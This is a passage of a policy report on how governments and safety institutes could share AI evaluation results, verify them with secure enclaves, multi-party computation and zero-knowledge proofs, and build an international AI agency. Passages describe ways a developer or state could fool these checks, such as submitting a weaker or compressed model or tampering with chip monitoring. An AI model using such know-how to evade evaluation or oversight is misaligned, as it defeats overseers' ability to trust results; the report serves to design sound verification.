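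These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, and the paper leaves the benefits of cooperation for later work. Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations only half a step worse than verification on three of the risks and equal to it on the fourth. They do not advise rivals against cooperating on evaluations, and they see less danger in testing whether models produce false or biased content than in testing cyber skills.

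The paper on rivals gives infrastructure its worst ratings, but it counts whole computing centres as infrastructure. Thurnherr's own framework uses the word differently and puts testing software in the share-by-default tier. The paper on rivals also says a general testing tool like Inspect is unlikely to expose national secrets. Larkfield's home government could similarly offer a rival its report template and its definition of an incident while withholding the puzzles, prompts and transcripts.

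### Guiding rivals, checking scores and warning in time

A score can help a rival even without the method behind it. Thurnherr accepts this, and Bucknall and colleagues add that a numerical test gives anyone building a dangerous system a way to measure progress. Rounding the score would hide little. Larkfield's model solved 37 of 56 puzzles, or 66 per cent, with a standard error of √(0.66 × 0.34 / 56), about 6 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 54 to 78 per cent, so a rival who learned only that the score was "between half and four-fifths" would know almost as much as one who knew the exact figure.

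A summary has to be coarser than that to protect anything. The institute and its ally could agree in advance on a few grades, such as "can take over a small, undefended network without human help". The ally would know whether to act, but a leaked grade would not show which puzzles the model failed or how close it was to the next grade. It would still show that a model can reach that grade. Only sharing the grade later or with fewer recipients reduces that risk.

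If an institute keeps its methods secret, a partner cannot check its scores. ISED suggests describing how evaluators built and validated the test, and adding background data and perhaps made-up examples. NAAIMES also advises evaluators who adjust a test during testing to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. These details let a partner judge whether the test was well designed, but the partner may not catch mistakes in how it was run. In the first joint exercise, the institutes had to compare code and output logs to explain Singapore's low arithmetic score.

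When the logs are too sensitive to share, a second institute can test the same model with its own private tasks. Thurnherr lists losing this duplication as one danger of sharing too much, because institutes that all copy one method will also copy its errors. The American and British tests of o1 support her point, since they gave different results for its hacking skills. The second institute needs access to the model, though techniques that let both sides keep their secrets during testing may eventually make that easier to arrange.

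The framework is weakest on urgent warnings. By default, the network gets nothing about a model before its release, and afterwards officials decide case by case, which may take weeks. GPT-6 Astra had been out for about three months when AISI published the Zero Energy results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations at the same time to revisit their risk assessments, though its deputy technology chief cautioned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Administrators can revisit those assessments without knowing which commands the models ran, so a similar warning could go to foreign partners well before the full report is ready.

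Institutes could write an emergency rule for this. If a finding put people at immediate risk, the institute would have 24 hours to tell all members which model was involved, what kind of system was in danger and what protective step to take, but it would leave out the method. Larkfield could object within a few hours, and silence would count as consent, much as it does for some requests in the Egmont Group. Larkfield and its home government would have to accept the rule in the access agreement, because neither is likely to agree to it during a crisis.

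*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, gives similar advice for an American testing body that was under discussion in July 2026. It recommends three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings shared only with the developer, and classified details of capabilities. It recommends setting up these levels before the first classified finding, because "national-security designations expand when left undefined".

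There is also a case for telling more people, at least about cyber risks. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argues that advanced AI tools should reach as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get them too, because defenders can use the tools to find and fix flaws first. The argument is about access to models, but it also applies to test results that help people fix problems. It is much weaker for results that include instructions for a biological weapon, because no software update can make those instructions harmless.

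### What has changed since 2025

Thurnherr assumed that the British and American institutes had privileged access to models, thanks largely to good relations with the companies, and warned that this advantage might not last. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model whose pre-release testing left out AISI, according to ITPro, and the White House request to hold back new models followed within weeks. Britain reportedly regained access, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that AISI can no longer take it for granted.

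Britain is therefore partly in the same position as the countries Thurnherr expected it to help. It still has private tests such as Zero Energy to offer, but for some American models it now has to ask what the United States will share. Her High Trust tier relies on exchanges between close allies, and the White House request concerned one of America's closest allies. Officials should now treat the home state's permission as a separate question and ask it first, because a refusal can make the other questions irrelevant.

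Nguyen and colleagues point out that access in the United States still depends on company consent, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement can determine what an institute may share before any official considers the tiers. The European AI Office can now demand access by law, so it has less reason to fear that a developer will stop cooperating. Thurnherr foresaw that legal powers would make companies' goodwill less important.

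Thurnherr expected both institutes to lead the network, but Britain now coordinates it alone. Britain can propose rules for sharing results, though it depends on the US government and the companies for results on the most capable American models.

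## Testing a model without revealing its secrets

An institute that sends a partner a grade instead of the transcripts is asking the partner to trust the grade. A foreign government cannot repeat the test, because Larkfield will not release its model and the institute will not release its questions, but the government still wants evidence that the result is genuine.

Under the usual arrangement, the institute relies on Larkfield's promise not to log its questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a promise may not prevent accidental leaks. It cites research that found strong signs of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. The institute could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has handed over a frontier model's weights to protect an outsider's test.

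Four methods reduce the trust that the parties need in each other.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Whom one must trust | Cost for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised test on the developer's premises | The institute's questions; the model stays where it is | The agreed result and the staff's notes | The developer, for the computers; the institute, for its report | The usual running cost, plus staff time |
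| Secure enclave | The model, questions and test program, all encrypted | The result and a signed certificate | The chip maker, the cloud company and the authors of the software | A few per cent to about 60 per cent extra on one chip; not yet practical for the largest models |
| Secure multi-party computation | The model and questions, each split into meaningless parts | The agreed result | The participants, not to combine their parts and usually to follow the procedure | Impractical so far |
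| Zero-knowledge proof | The model and questions, both on the developer's computers | Answers, each with a proof | The mathematics and the software | Hours of chip time for a short test, years for a long one |

### A supervised test

Institute staff could take their questions to Larkfield's offices, run them on servers that Larkfield has disconnected from the internet, and watch someone wipe the questions afterwards. This resembles managed access at a chemical plant. The method works for a model of any size because the model runs on its usual machines.

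But staff who watch a server cannot see everything it records or tell whether the model on it is the one Larkfield plans to sell. A foreign government must rely on the institute's account unless it sends an observer. METR's embedded assessment of March 2026 is the closest public example.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to sign messages so that outsiders can recognise that they came from genuine hardware. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory, so a cloud company's technician who examined that memory would find only scrambled data.

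The two sides also need to know which program is running inside. As the software loads, the chip computes a short fingerprint of each layer, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. The chip then signs the list of hashes, producing a report called an attestation. Each side sends the chip a fresh random number to include in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

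A hash is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to. The software's developers therefore publish the source code in a form that anyone can rebuild to get the same hash. If someone has substituted a different program, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the code and getting a different hash.

Larkfield and the institute may also want to hide parts of their own code. In the system that Trask and colleagues describe, a tool checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

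### From sealed files to a certificate

Suppose several governments want to know whether Larkfield's model has expert knowledge of attacks on power grids. The institute has 200 private questions, worded as a defender would ask them so that the version meant for release will not refuse to answer. Everyone agrees in advance that the model passes if it answers fewer than 120 correctly.

Larkfield and the institute first swap dummy versions of the model and the questions to check that their programs work together. They rent an enclave from a cloud company that neither of them owns. Whoever rents it can switch it off but has no other special power over it. Each side asks for an attestation, compares the hashes with the ones it expects, and approves the test program. Larkfield then sends the encrypted model and the institute sends the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the model, marks the answers,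 counts 108 correct ones and releases only the word "pass". It then shuts down, which destroys the key.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a certificate for this purpose. It contains hashes of the model, the audit code and the audit data (here, the questions), along with the result. The enclave signs the certificate and publishes it in a public register, where a foreign government can check it.

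| Entry on the certificate | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model | Which exact model took the test | Whether Larkfield sells that model |
| Hash of the test program | The program applied the agreed rules | Whether its prompts drew out the model's full ability |
| Hash of the questions | Nobody changed the questions afterwards | Whether the questions were good |
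| "Pass" | The model got fewer than 120 right | How close it came to failing |
| Signature | A genuine chip ran this software | Whether someone has broken the chip's protection |

When the institute retires the questions, it can publish them, and anyone can compute their hash to confirm that the test used them. Until then, foreign governments have to either trust that the institute wrote hard enough questions or bring their own.

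Poor elicitation could make the certificate badly misleading. In the first joint exercise, a better prompt added 9.4 points on one benchmark. The same gain would take Larkfield's model from 54 to 63.4 per cent and turn its pass into a fail, but the signature would be equally valid in both cases. A model that would get 62 per cent of all such questions right would still pass about one test in four by chance. Governments could ask for the exact score as well as the verdict, and for results with several different prompts.

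The certificate also doesn't stop Larkfield from selling a different model. To prevent this, Schnabl and colleagues propose running the public service in an enclave as well. The enclave compares the hash of the model it loads with the one on the certificate and stops if they differ. It also signs each reply to a customer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods. It adds that Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's replies to a specific set of weights.

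Even so, any update to the weights changes the hash, so Larkfield would need a new test each time or an agreed rule for minor changes. Larkfield could also give the model new tools, which might make it more dangerous without changing the hash.

### Pilots from 2024 to 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tested an enclave with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how the partners used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for their secrets. The session took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, but moving the files, running the test and delivering the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation, even though they were all on the same call.

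Elicitation involves many small changes. If each one needed a new approval at that pace, 100 changes would take about 45 hours. An institute would do better to get approval for a program that lets it vary its prompts freely.

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype in 2025 with Llama 3.1 8B, a public model with 8 billion parameters. It ran on ordinary processors because their Amazon enclave could not use graphics chips, which normally run AI models. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Much of the extra cost came from the ordinary processors, since the same work on them cost $2.61 without an enclave. The team expected a version with suitable graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

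They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model, which could also handle longer texts. The design includes a signed record that the compressed model came from the original, but this does not show that the two are equally capable, so a dangerous model might pass in its compressed form.

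The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. On 27 August Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model from its cheaper range, in an enclave on Google's cloud (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or replies.

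Singapore's test is the closest yet to what a government needs when its country has no leading AI developer. Singapore's institute tested Google's private model on secret questions without showing them to the company, but it could do so only because Google agreed.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the protection. Google's software for running the model contained proprietary parts, so the testers could not inspect all the code, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild every layer of the system and get the same hash. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. AVERI and Singapore may have been content with that, but a government that distrusted Google would want someone else to supply at least the cloud and the attestation service.

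Even with a different cloud company, the chip maker would still have to be trusted. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, whose chips these systems use, are all American, so an enclave offers less reassurance to a government that fears what the United States might ask them to do. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several makers' enclaves. Someone would then have to break every enclave to forge the same result on each. If three enclaves each had an independent 2 per cent chance of being broken, the chance that all three were broken would be 0.02³, or 0.0008 per cent. However, the model and questions would be in all three enclaves, so the chance that at least one leaked them would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent.

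NIST has also announced work with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers' and data owners' assets. NIST plans to use the findings in voluntary standards and best practices.

#### The cost of a larger model

Measurements of how much enclaves slow a model differ widely. Reports on both OpenMined pilots cite an outside figure of less than 5 per cent but give none of their own. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on an NVIDIA H200 chip and measured a throughput overhead of 63 per cent with one request at a time and 35 per cent with 64. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found an overhead in the low single digits when engineers had set the system up well.

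The Blackwell study also found that the overhead depends on the amount of encrypted traffic between chips. This matters for frontier models because they do not fit on one chip. The chip in the Gemini pilot had 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas the AViD report puts the weights of the most powerful models at several terabytes and describes current enclaves as generally unsuitable for running them at scale. A 2-terabyte model would need at least 25 such chips just to hold its weights. The 2024 pilot team warned that the timing of messages between many chips could reveal something about the model. Even a 60 per cent overhead would be acceptable for a single test, so getting a whole cluster of chips to work securely is probably the harder problem.

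### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. The protection comes from mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip maker.

One common technique splits each secret into random-looking parts. Suppose the institute's secret is 7 and Larkfield's is 5, and they want only the sum. The institute splits 7 into 19 and −12, keeps the −12 and sends Larkfield the 19. Larkfield splits 5 into 30 and −25, keeps the 30 and sends the institute the −25. Larkfield's two parts add up to 49 and the institute's to −37, and adding these totals gives 12. Neither received the other's secret, but each can work it out by subtracting its own from 12. Revealing only a single "pass" after 200 questions would give away far less.

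An AI model also multiplies and compares numbers billions of times, and many of those steps require the two sides to exchange messages. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cut this communication by a factor of 1.4 to 30 compared with earlier systems of the same type, on models similar to the small language models GPT-2 and BERT. *FuseFSS* (2026) tested its method on texts of 128 tokens, about the length of a paragraph. The method assumes that both servers follow the procedure honestly, which rival governments might not want to rely on.

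Adding governments as participants would slow the calculation further. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the time for one answer from under a second to several seconds, even with very small models and not counting internet delays. *SecMoE* (2026) notes a gap between the models in such experiments and those in practical use. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and a model with a trillion would be about 8,000 times larger. *SharedRequest* (2026) concludes that the amount of computation and communication required limits these methods in practice.

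The method also gives outsiders no certificate, so a foreign government that did not take part would need further proof that Larkfield had supplied the right model and that the two participants had reported the true result.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, Larkfield can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model. It first publishes a fingerprint c of its weights W. For each question x and answer y, it then proves that

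there is a W such that C(W) = c and f(W, x) = y

where C is the rule for making fingerprints and f is the calculation that the model performs. Anyone with the question, the answer and the proof can check this without seeing W. If Larkfield had secretly used another model, it could not realistically produce a valid proof.

The proof protects only Larkfield's secrets, because Larkfield has to see the questions to run the model on them. An institute could use questions it was about to retire, or combine the proof with another method. Proofs may be more useful after release, when Larkfield could show customers that their replies come from the model that passed the test.

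Producing a proof takes much more computation than running the model, but checking it is quick. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a system called zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters, and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a speed of about 57 tokens a minute on ordinary processors, for a model with only 270 million parameters.

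Newer systems are far faster. *Sable* (2026) compares them by proving time per parameter and token, which is 30.2 trillionths of a second for zkLLM and 0.56 for the newer FlashProve, partly because FlashProve runs on better chips. These rates allow a rough estimate for a frontier model:

time = rate × parameters × tokens

Suppose a model uses a trillion parameters for each token, and 200 questions with their answers come to 100,000 tokens. The proofs would take about 16 hours on one chip at FlashProve's rate, and 35 days at zkLLM's. Proofs for one of AISI's simulated attacks with a limit of 100 million tokens could take almost two years even at the faster rate, though many chips could share the work. The actual times may be longer, because FlashProve's figure comes from texts of 1,024 tokens, and longer texts need more computation per token.

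To save time, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of a model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. It reports one run with a 70-billion-parameter model. If a checker samples 8 of 80 layers and one layer is false, the chance of catching it is 10 per cent, so the checker needs a bigger sample or many repeated checks. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a different shortcut that takes milliseconds, but its proofs disclose some of the model's weights. The AViD report predicts that real-time proofs for frontier models will become increasingly plausible in the coming years.

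### Six layers for checking an agreement

A certificate for one model gives a government no information about models that Larkfield has not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, addresses this larger problem. The goal is to let states check each other's compliance with AI rules, even states determined to hide violations, while keeping models, data and code confidential. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

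They divide the task into four checks. Inspectors would confirm that declared models and their outputs were produced as claimed, that the evaluation results are correct, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden data centres. The enclave test of Larkfield's model would help mainly with checking the evaluation results.

Six largely independent layers of verification could support these checks. Each could in principle provide enough evidence by itself, so the system would still work if one failed.

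| Layer | How it would work | Unsolved problem or main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential analysis | Checking that a finished chip matches its published design, and getting well-tested designs into leading chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips | Showing from this traffic that the chips did only the declared work |
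| Analog sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, while trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Predicting how much power honest work needs, and spotting data made to deceive a partial repeat |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
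| National intelligence | Agencies look for violations themselves | Other countries cannot easily verify the findings |

Engineers would also have to build small computing clusters that both sides can guard, and enclosures that show if anyone has tampered with the equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three layers until this work has made substantial progress. They call for funding, pilot projects and teams that try to defeat the designs. Their conclusions draw on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and the paper had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

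The AViD report likewise says that attestations from enclaves in a data centre controlled by a hostile state are insufficient by themselves, and that measurements from outside should be harder to manipulate. Power readings are also too coarse to reveal much about a model's design, which could make them easier for a government to accept. But they cannot show how well a model performs on a test, so inspectors would still need one of the other methods for the evaluation.

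The three layers that rely on people need no new hardware, and governments could start using them with relatively little preparation. A Larkfield engineer who knew the company had submitted a weaker model for testing could expose the deception even if every signature on the certificate was valid.

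## Proposals for a central international AI agency

Members of the evaluation network may keep all their results private, and confidential testing requires the developer's consent. Since 2023, researchers have proposed a stronger arrangement in which a central organisation would set rules for advanced AI and check compliance. People often call this "an IAEA for AI", but the proposals differ a good deal, above all in how much secret material the organisation's staff would see.

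### Two surveys of the options

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes four kinds of body. A scientific commission would report on the benefits and risks of AI, and a public-private partnership would bring advanced models to countries that lack them. Secret test results matter more to the other two. An "Advanced AI Governance Organization" would set standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. An "AI Safety Project" would give leading researchers access to companies' models so that they could work on making the models safer.

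Monitoring can be more or less intrusive. States can report on themselves, as they do on greenhouse gases under the Paris Agreement. An international body can check each country's regulations, as already happens in aviation and shipping, or send inspectors to large data centres, somewhat as the IAEA sends them to nuclear plants. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to become harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. Five of the eleven researchers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose models such a body would examine.

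*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts 49 proposals into seven models. Evaluation data could play a part in four of them: bodies that coordinate regulation, enforce restrictions, respond to emergencies or do joint research. Some proposals are supranational. Rumman Chowdhury, for example, wanted a body whose decisions would bind companies and that could order them to stop using a model. Miotti proposed an international consortium that would run the world's only facility for the most advanced AI, while states banned comparable work everywhere else. The consortium would not need to request confidential data from foreign developers, because no one else would be developing such AI.

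A joint research body would have particular trouble with secrecy because its staff would need deep access to models. Ho and colleagues suggest keeping information in separate compartments, controlling how researchers use each model, and reviewing projects internally. They also worry that the body would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models.

### Three designs

Two of the proposals are detailed enough to compare. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would check companies and data centres. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check governments instead.

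In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement with a narrower aim. The agreement would have a coalition led by the United States and China stop everyone, including its own members, from building such AI for now.

| | International AI Agency (2024) | International AI Organization (2023) | US-Chinese coalition (2025) |
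|---|---|---|---|
| What data come in | Companies' safety documents, findings of national institutes, signals from chips, later the results of audits | Each country's AI rules, and evidence that its regulator enforces them | Where AI chips are and what they do |
| Who sees them | Agency staff; national institutes can keep the detailed test files | The organisation's assessors; companies' secrets stay with the home regulator | The coalition's inspectors |
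| Who decides | The agency judges compliance, and chip-exporting states act on it | The organisation certifies, and member states apply the trade rules | The member states |
| What a state gains by joining | Advanced chips, help with using AI, assurance about other states | Access to markets and perhaps chips, help with regulation | Assurance that no rival is building superhuman AI |
| What happens on refusal | The state cannot buy the newest chips in large numbers | Members refuse its AI products and may refuse it chips | Members withhold chips and can take further measures |

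### An agency that grows out of the testing institutes

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expects governments to build the agency he proposes in stages. He points out that the IAEA also started small, with its first safeguards covering only research reactors and small power reactors. His agency would grow out of the national institutes and the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. Events so far have only partly matched the early phases he proposed.

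| Phase | Plan | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National institutes test the new generation of models | Several do, when the companies and the home state allow it |
| 2 | The network sets up secure ways to share data and tests models together | Three joint exercises on methods, but no agreed rule for sharing results |
| 3 | Summits agree on dangerous levels of capability and on how to respond to them | The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025 |
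| 4 | The agency monitors companies, at first by comparing documents and later by remote checks on chips | Only the EU's AI Office has comparable powers, and only over firms that sell in Europe |
| 5 | Inspectors audit the largest data centres | Not begun |

The national institutes would do the first capability tests. Once they agreed on how to test for a particular danger and regulators adopted that method, it would in effect be an international standard. The institutes could also divide the work, with one concentrating on biology, for instance, and another on examining models' internal workings. Belfield thinks institutes will want to tell each other when a company plans to start training a model, and to exchange collections of dangerous answers. He says they will need secure systems for this, but says less about why a government might refuse to use them.

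Suppose Larkfield's home state joins. Before training its next model, Larkfield notifies its government and submits a reasoned case that the training is safe. The home institute tests the finished model. In a published policy, Larkfield has also promised stronger computer security once a model can take over a small network. The agency's staff read the policy, learn from the institute that the model has reached that level, and ask whether the stronger security is in place. They need the institute's conclusion, but not the transcripts.

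They also want to know whether Larkfield is secretly training something else. One technique is to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work, and the auditor doesn't learn what that work is. Inspectors could later visit the data centre and open a random sample of racks to check whether anyone had tampered with the chips' monitoring features. If Larkfield has tampered with 50 of 1,000 racks and inspectors open 40, they have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. If it has tampered with only ten, the chance falls to about one in three. But small-scale cheating matters less, because the largest secret training runs would need a great many chips.

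None of these checks on chips shows what a model can do. Belfield allows that auditors might eventually run evaluations at the data centres, in which case they would handle the same secrets as a national institute. He asks for research and pilot projects to find procedures that do not spread those secrets. The enclaves that Google DeepMind and Singapore tried in 2026 are one candidate.

#### Chips as the reward

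Belfield proposes a second treaty, a "Secure Chips Agreement", to give governments a reason to let foreign auditors in. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts exports of nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards. Because chips lose their value quickly as better ones appear, a state could not stockpile them, leave the agency and stay competitive for long.

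Many steps in making these advanced chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. These chips also make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so the agreement would not affect ordinary computers and phones. A register could start with reports from just six companies, including NVIDIA, which designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes them.

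To catch smuggling, a trusted computer could send each chip a signal and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip 7,000 kilometres farther away than its owner claims would add at least 70 milliseconds to the round trip. Belfield's figure of a few microseconds for a chip moved from Europe to China is far too low. The owner cannot make a reply travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is close by. A slow reply could also come from a congested network or a deliberate delay by the owner.

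Under the chip agreement, a finding of non-compliance would cut off a state's chip supplies directly, whereas sanctions after a censure by the IAEA's Board still depend on the Security Council. Governments would therefore fight harder over who makes the finding. Belfield proposes no board or voting rule for the agency. He foresees resentment among big buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and complaints that a few states are deciding who may own a powerful technology.

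He also doubts that China would join, given the hostility between the US and China, China's anger at existing export controls, and fear of Chinese espionage. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely. That agency would have no inspectors in China, the country its members most want to know about.

The reward works only if exporters withhold chips from states outside the scheme. In 2024 Belfield expected American controls to tighten. VOA, an American government broadcaster, reported that by November 2026 the United States was allowing some sales of NVIDIA's H200 chip to China under licence. NVIDIA has newer designs than the H200, and Washington can still refuse a licence. But a government that can get good chips by negotiating with Washington has less reason to accept inspections.

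### A body that certifies states

Robert Trager and his eleven co-authors take aviation as their model. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground a plane, but the American aviation authority can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO's standards. Other large markets have related rules, so governments take the standards seriously.

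The International AI Organization would do the same for AI. It would set minimum standards and certify countries that put them into law and enforce them. As an example, Trager and colleagues suggest that each country should require three kinds of licence:

- for developing and releasing any model whose training takes more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations
- for companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power
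- for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips

Larkfield would apply for its licences to its home regulator, which would read the training plans, see the test results and order any changes. The international assessors would examine the home state's law, whether the regulator has enough skilled staff, and how it has dealt with companies that broke the rules. They would not routinely need the transcripts, the test tasks, the wording of a jailbreak or the model itself.

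Trager and colleagues chose this arrangement largely to protect secrets. They think dangerous knowledge would probably spread if international staff examined the most advanced companies directly, because a proper safety check requires a close look at how developers build their systems. National regulators would act as a "firewall" and could respond to a violation faster than an agency that has to refer it to the Security Council. The firewall would also benefit companies, and two of the twelve authors worked for Microsoft.

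#### Where secrets still get through

Setting the standards takes some inside knowledge. Suppose the threshold for a licence is 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and Larkfield finds a training method that is ten times as efficient. It can now build an equally dangerous model with

10<sup>24</sup> / 10 = 10<sup>23</sup> operations

The organisation ought to lower its threshold, but if Larkfield's home state explains why, other governments will learn that a tenfold improvement is possible. They would still not know the method, which is the more valuable secret. The home state could instead recommend the new threshold without giving its reasons. Trager and colleagues compare this to a government giving the IAEA intelligence without revealing how it was obtained. They accept that unexplained advice persuades fewer people. The paper recommends the IAEA secrecy rules that Allison Carnegie, a co-author,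 has studied. It still expects states to withhold some of the information the organisation would need.

Small countries may not be able to afford their own regulators. The organisation would monitor such a country's companies directly if the country asked, and the organisation's staff would then see commercial secrets after all. They would be unlikely to see the most sensitive ones, since the leading developers are in countries that can afford their own regulators.

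#### Trade penalties

Certified countries would refuse to import AI products from places without a certificate, as well as other goods made with the help of uncertified AI. They could also refuse to export chips to those places. If Larkfield's home state lost its certificate, other companies there would therefore suffer too. A car maker that used Larkfield's model to design an engine could lose its foreign customers, and would press its government to comply. Customs officers would have trouble enforcing the import ban, because they couldn't tell from an engine which model helped design it. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods.

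They suggest making these trade rules a condition of the certificate. Governments usually hesitate to punish each other, since each hopes that another will bear the cost. If a country must have the penalties in its law to be certified, they apply automatically, and a government that wants to spare an offender has to get the rules changed. However, the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets left.

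In support, the paper cites aviation, where accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, although airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. Better aircraft must account for much of that improvement. The paper also cites the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak rules. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. This is better evidence that pressure changes laws, though it does not show that criminals launder less money.

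The more serious doubt is whether the home regulator will be honest. Hans Blix, when he ran the IAEA, compared its work to a lift company's inspections, and remarked that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the lift might not be as credible. A government that wants its own AI company to win has a motive to overlook a bad test result, and assessors who never see the results may not notice. Certifying governments works best for detecting weak laws and underpaid regulators, but without the evaluation data it is much harder to catch a competent regulator that chooses to lie.

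### Stopping instead of testing

MIRI's draft avoids much of this difficulty by setting limits that are simpler to check. It would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the level at which European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Anyone who owns chips with more combined computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's widely used H100s would have to keep them where inspectors can monitor them. The inspectors would count the chips and check what they were doing, which is closer to weighing plutonium than to judging whether a model is good at hacking. Larkfield could not train its next model, so governments would have no new scores or jailbreaks to argue over.

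The draft also prohibits research that could lead to superhuman AI by other routes. Inspectors would find this ban much harder to verify, since a researcher with a promising idea may need only a few chips. Governments would have to give up an industry they are competing to lead, and MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Objections and replies

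#### Counting software

Uranium is heavy, radioactive and hard to copy, while anyone who steals a trained model can copy it in hours. Belfield replies that training a model still requires physical infrastructure. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. He expected that by 2030 the largest training run could take 10,000 times as many, using tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Nobody could hide such a site from satellites, and only a few companies could pay for it.

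The reply is good for the moment at which a company trains a record-breaking model, but it weakens afterwards. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. After t years,

cost = original cost × 10<sup>−t/2</sup>

A model that costs 1 billion dollars to train today would cost 100 million in two years and 10 million in four. By then hundreds of companies could afford to train one, and an agency that monitored only the largest data centres would miss them. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so someone who stole one could run it without a large data centre. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would make much less sense if computing power stopped driving AI progress.

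Maas and Villalobos cite a critic named Stewart, who thinks that nobody can safeguard AI the way the IAEA safeguards uranium. He prefers the example of the IAEA's advisory missions, which assess how well a country's own regulators protect nuclear sites, so his argument supports certifying states.

#### A target for thieves

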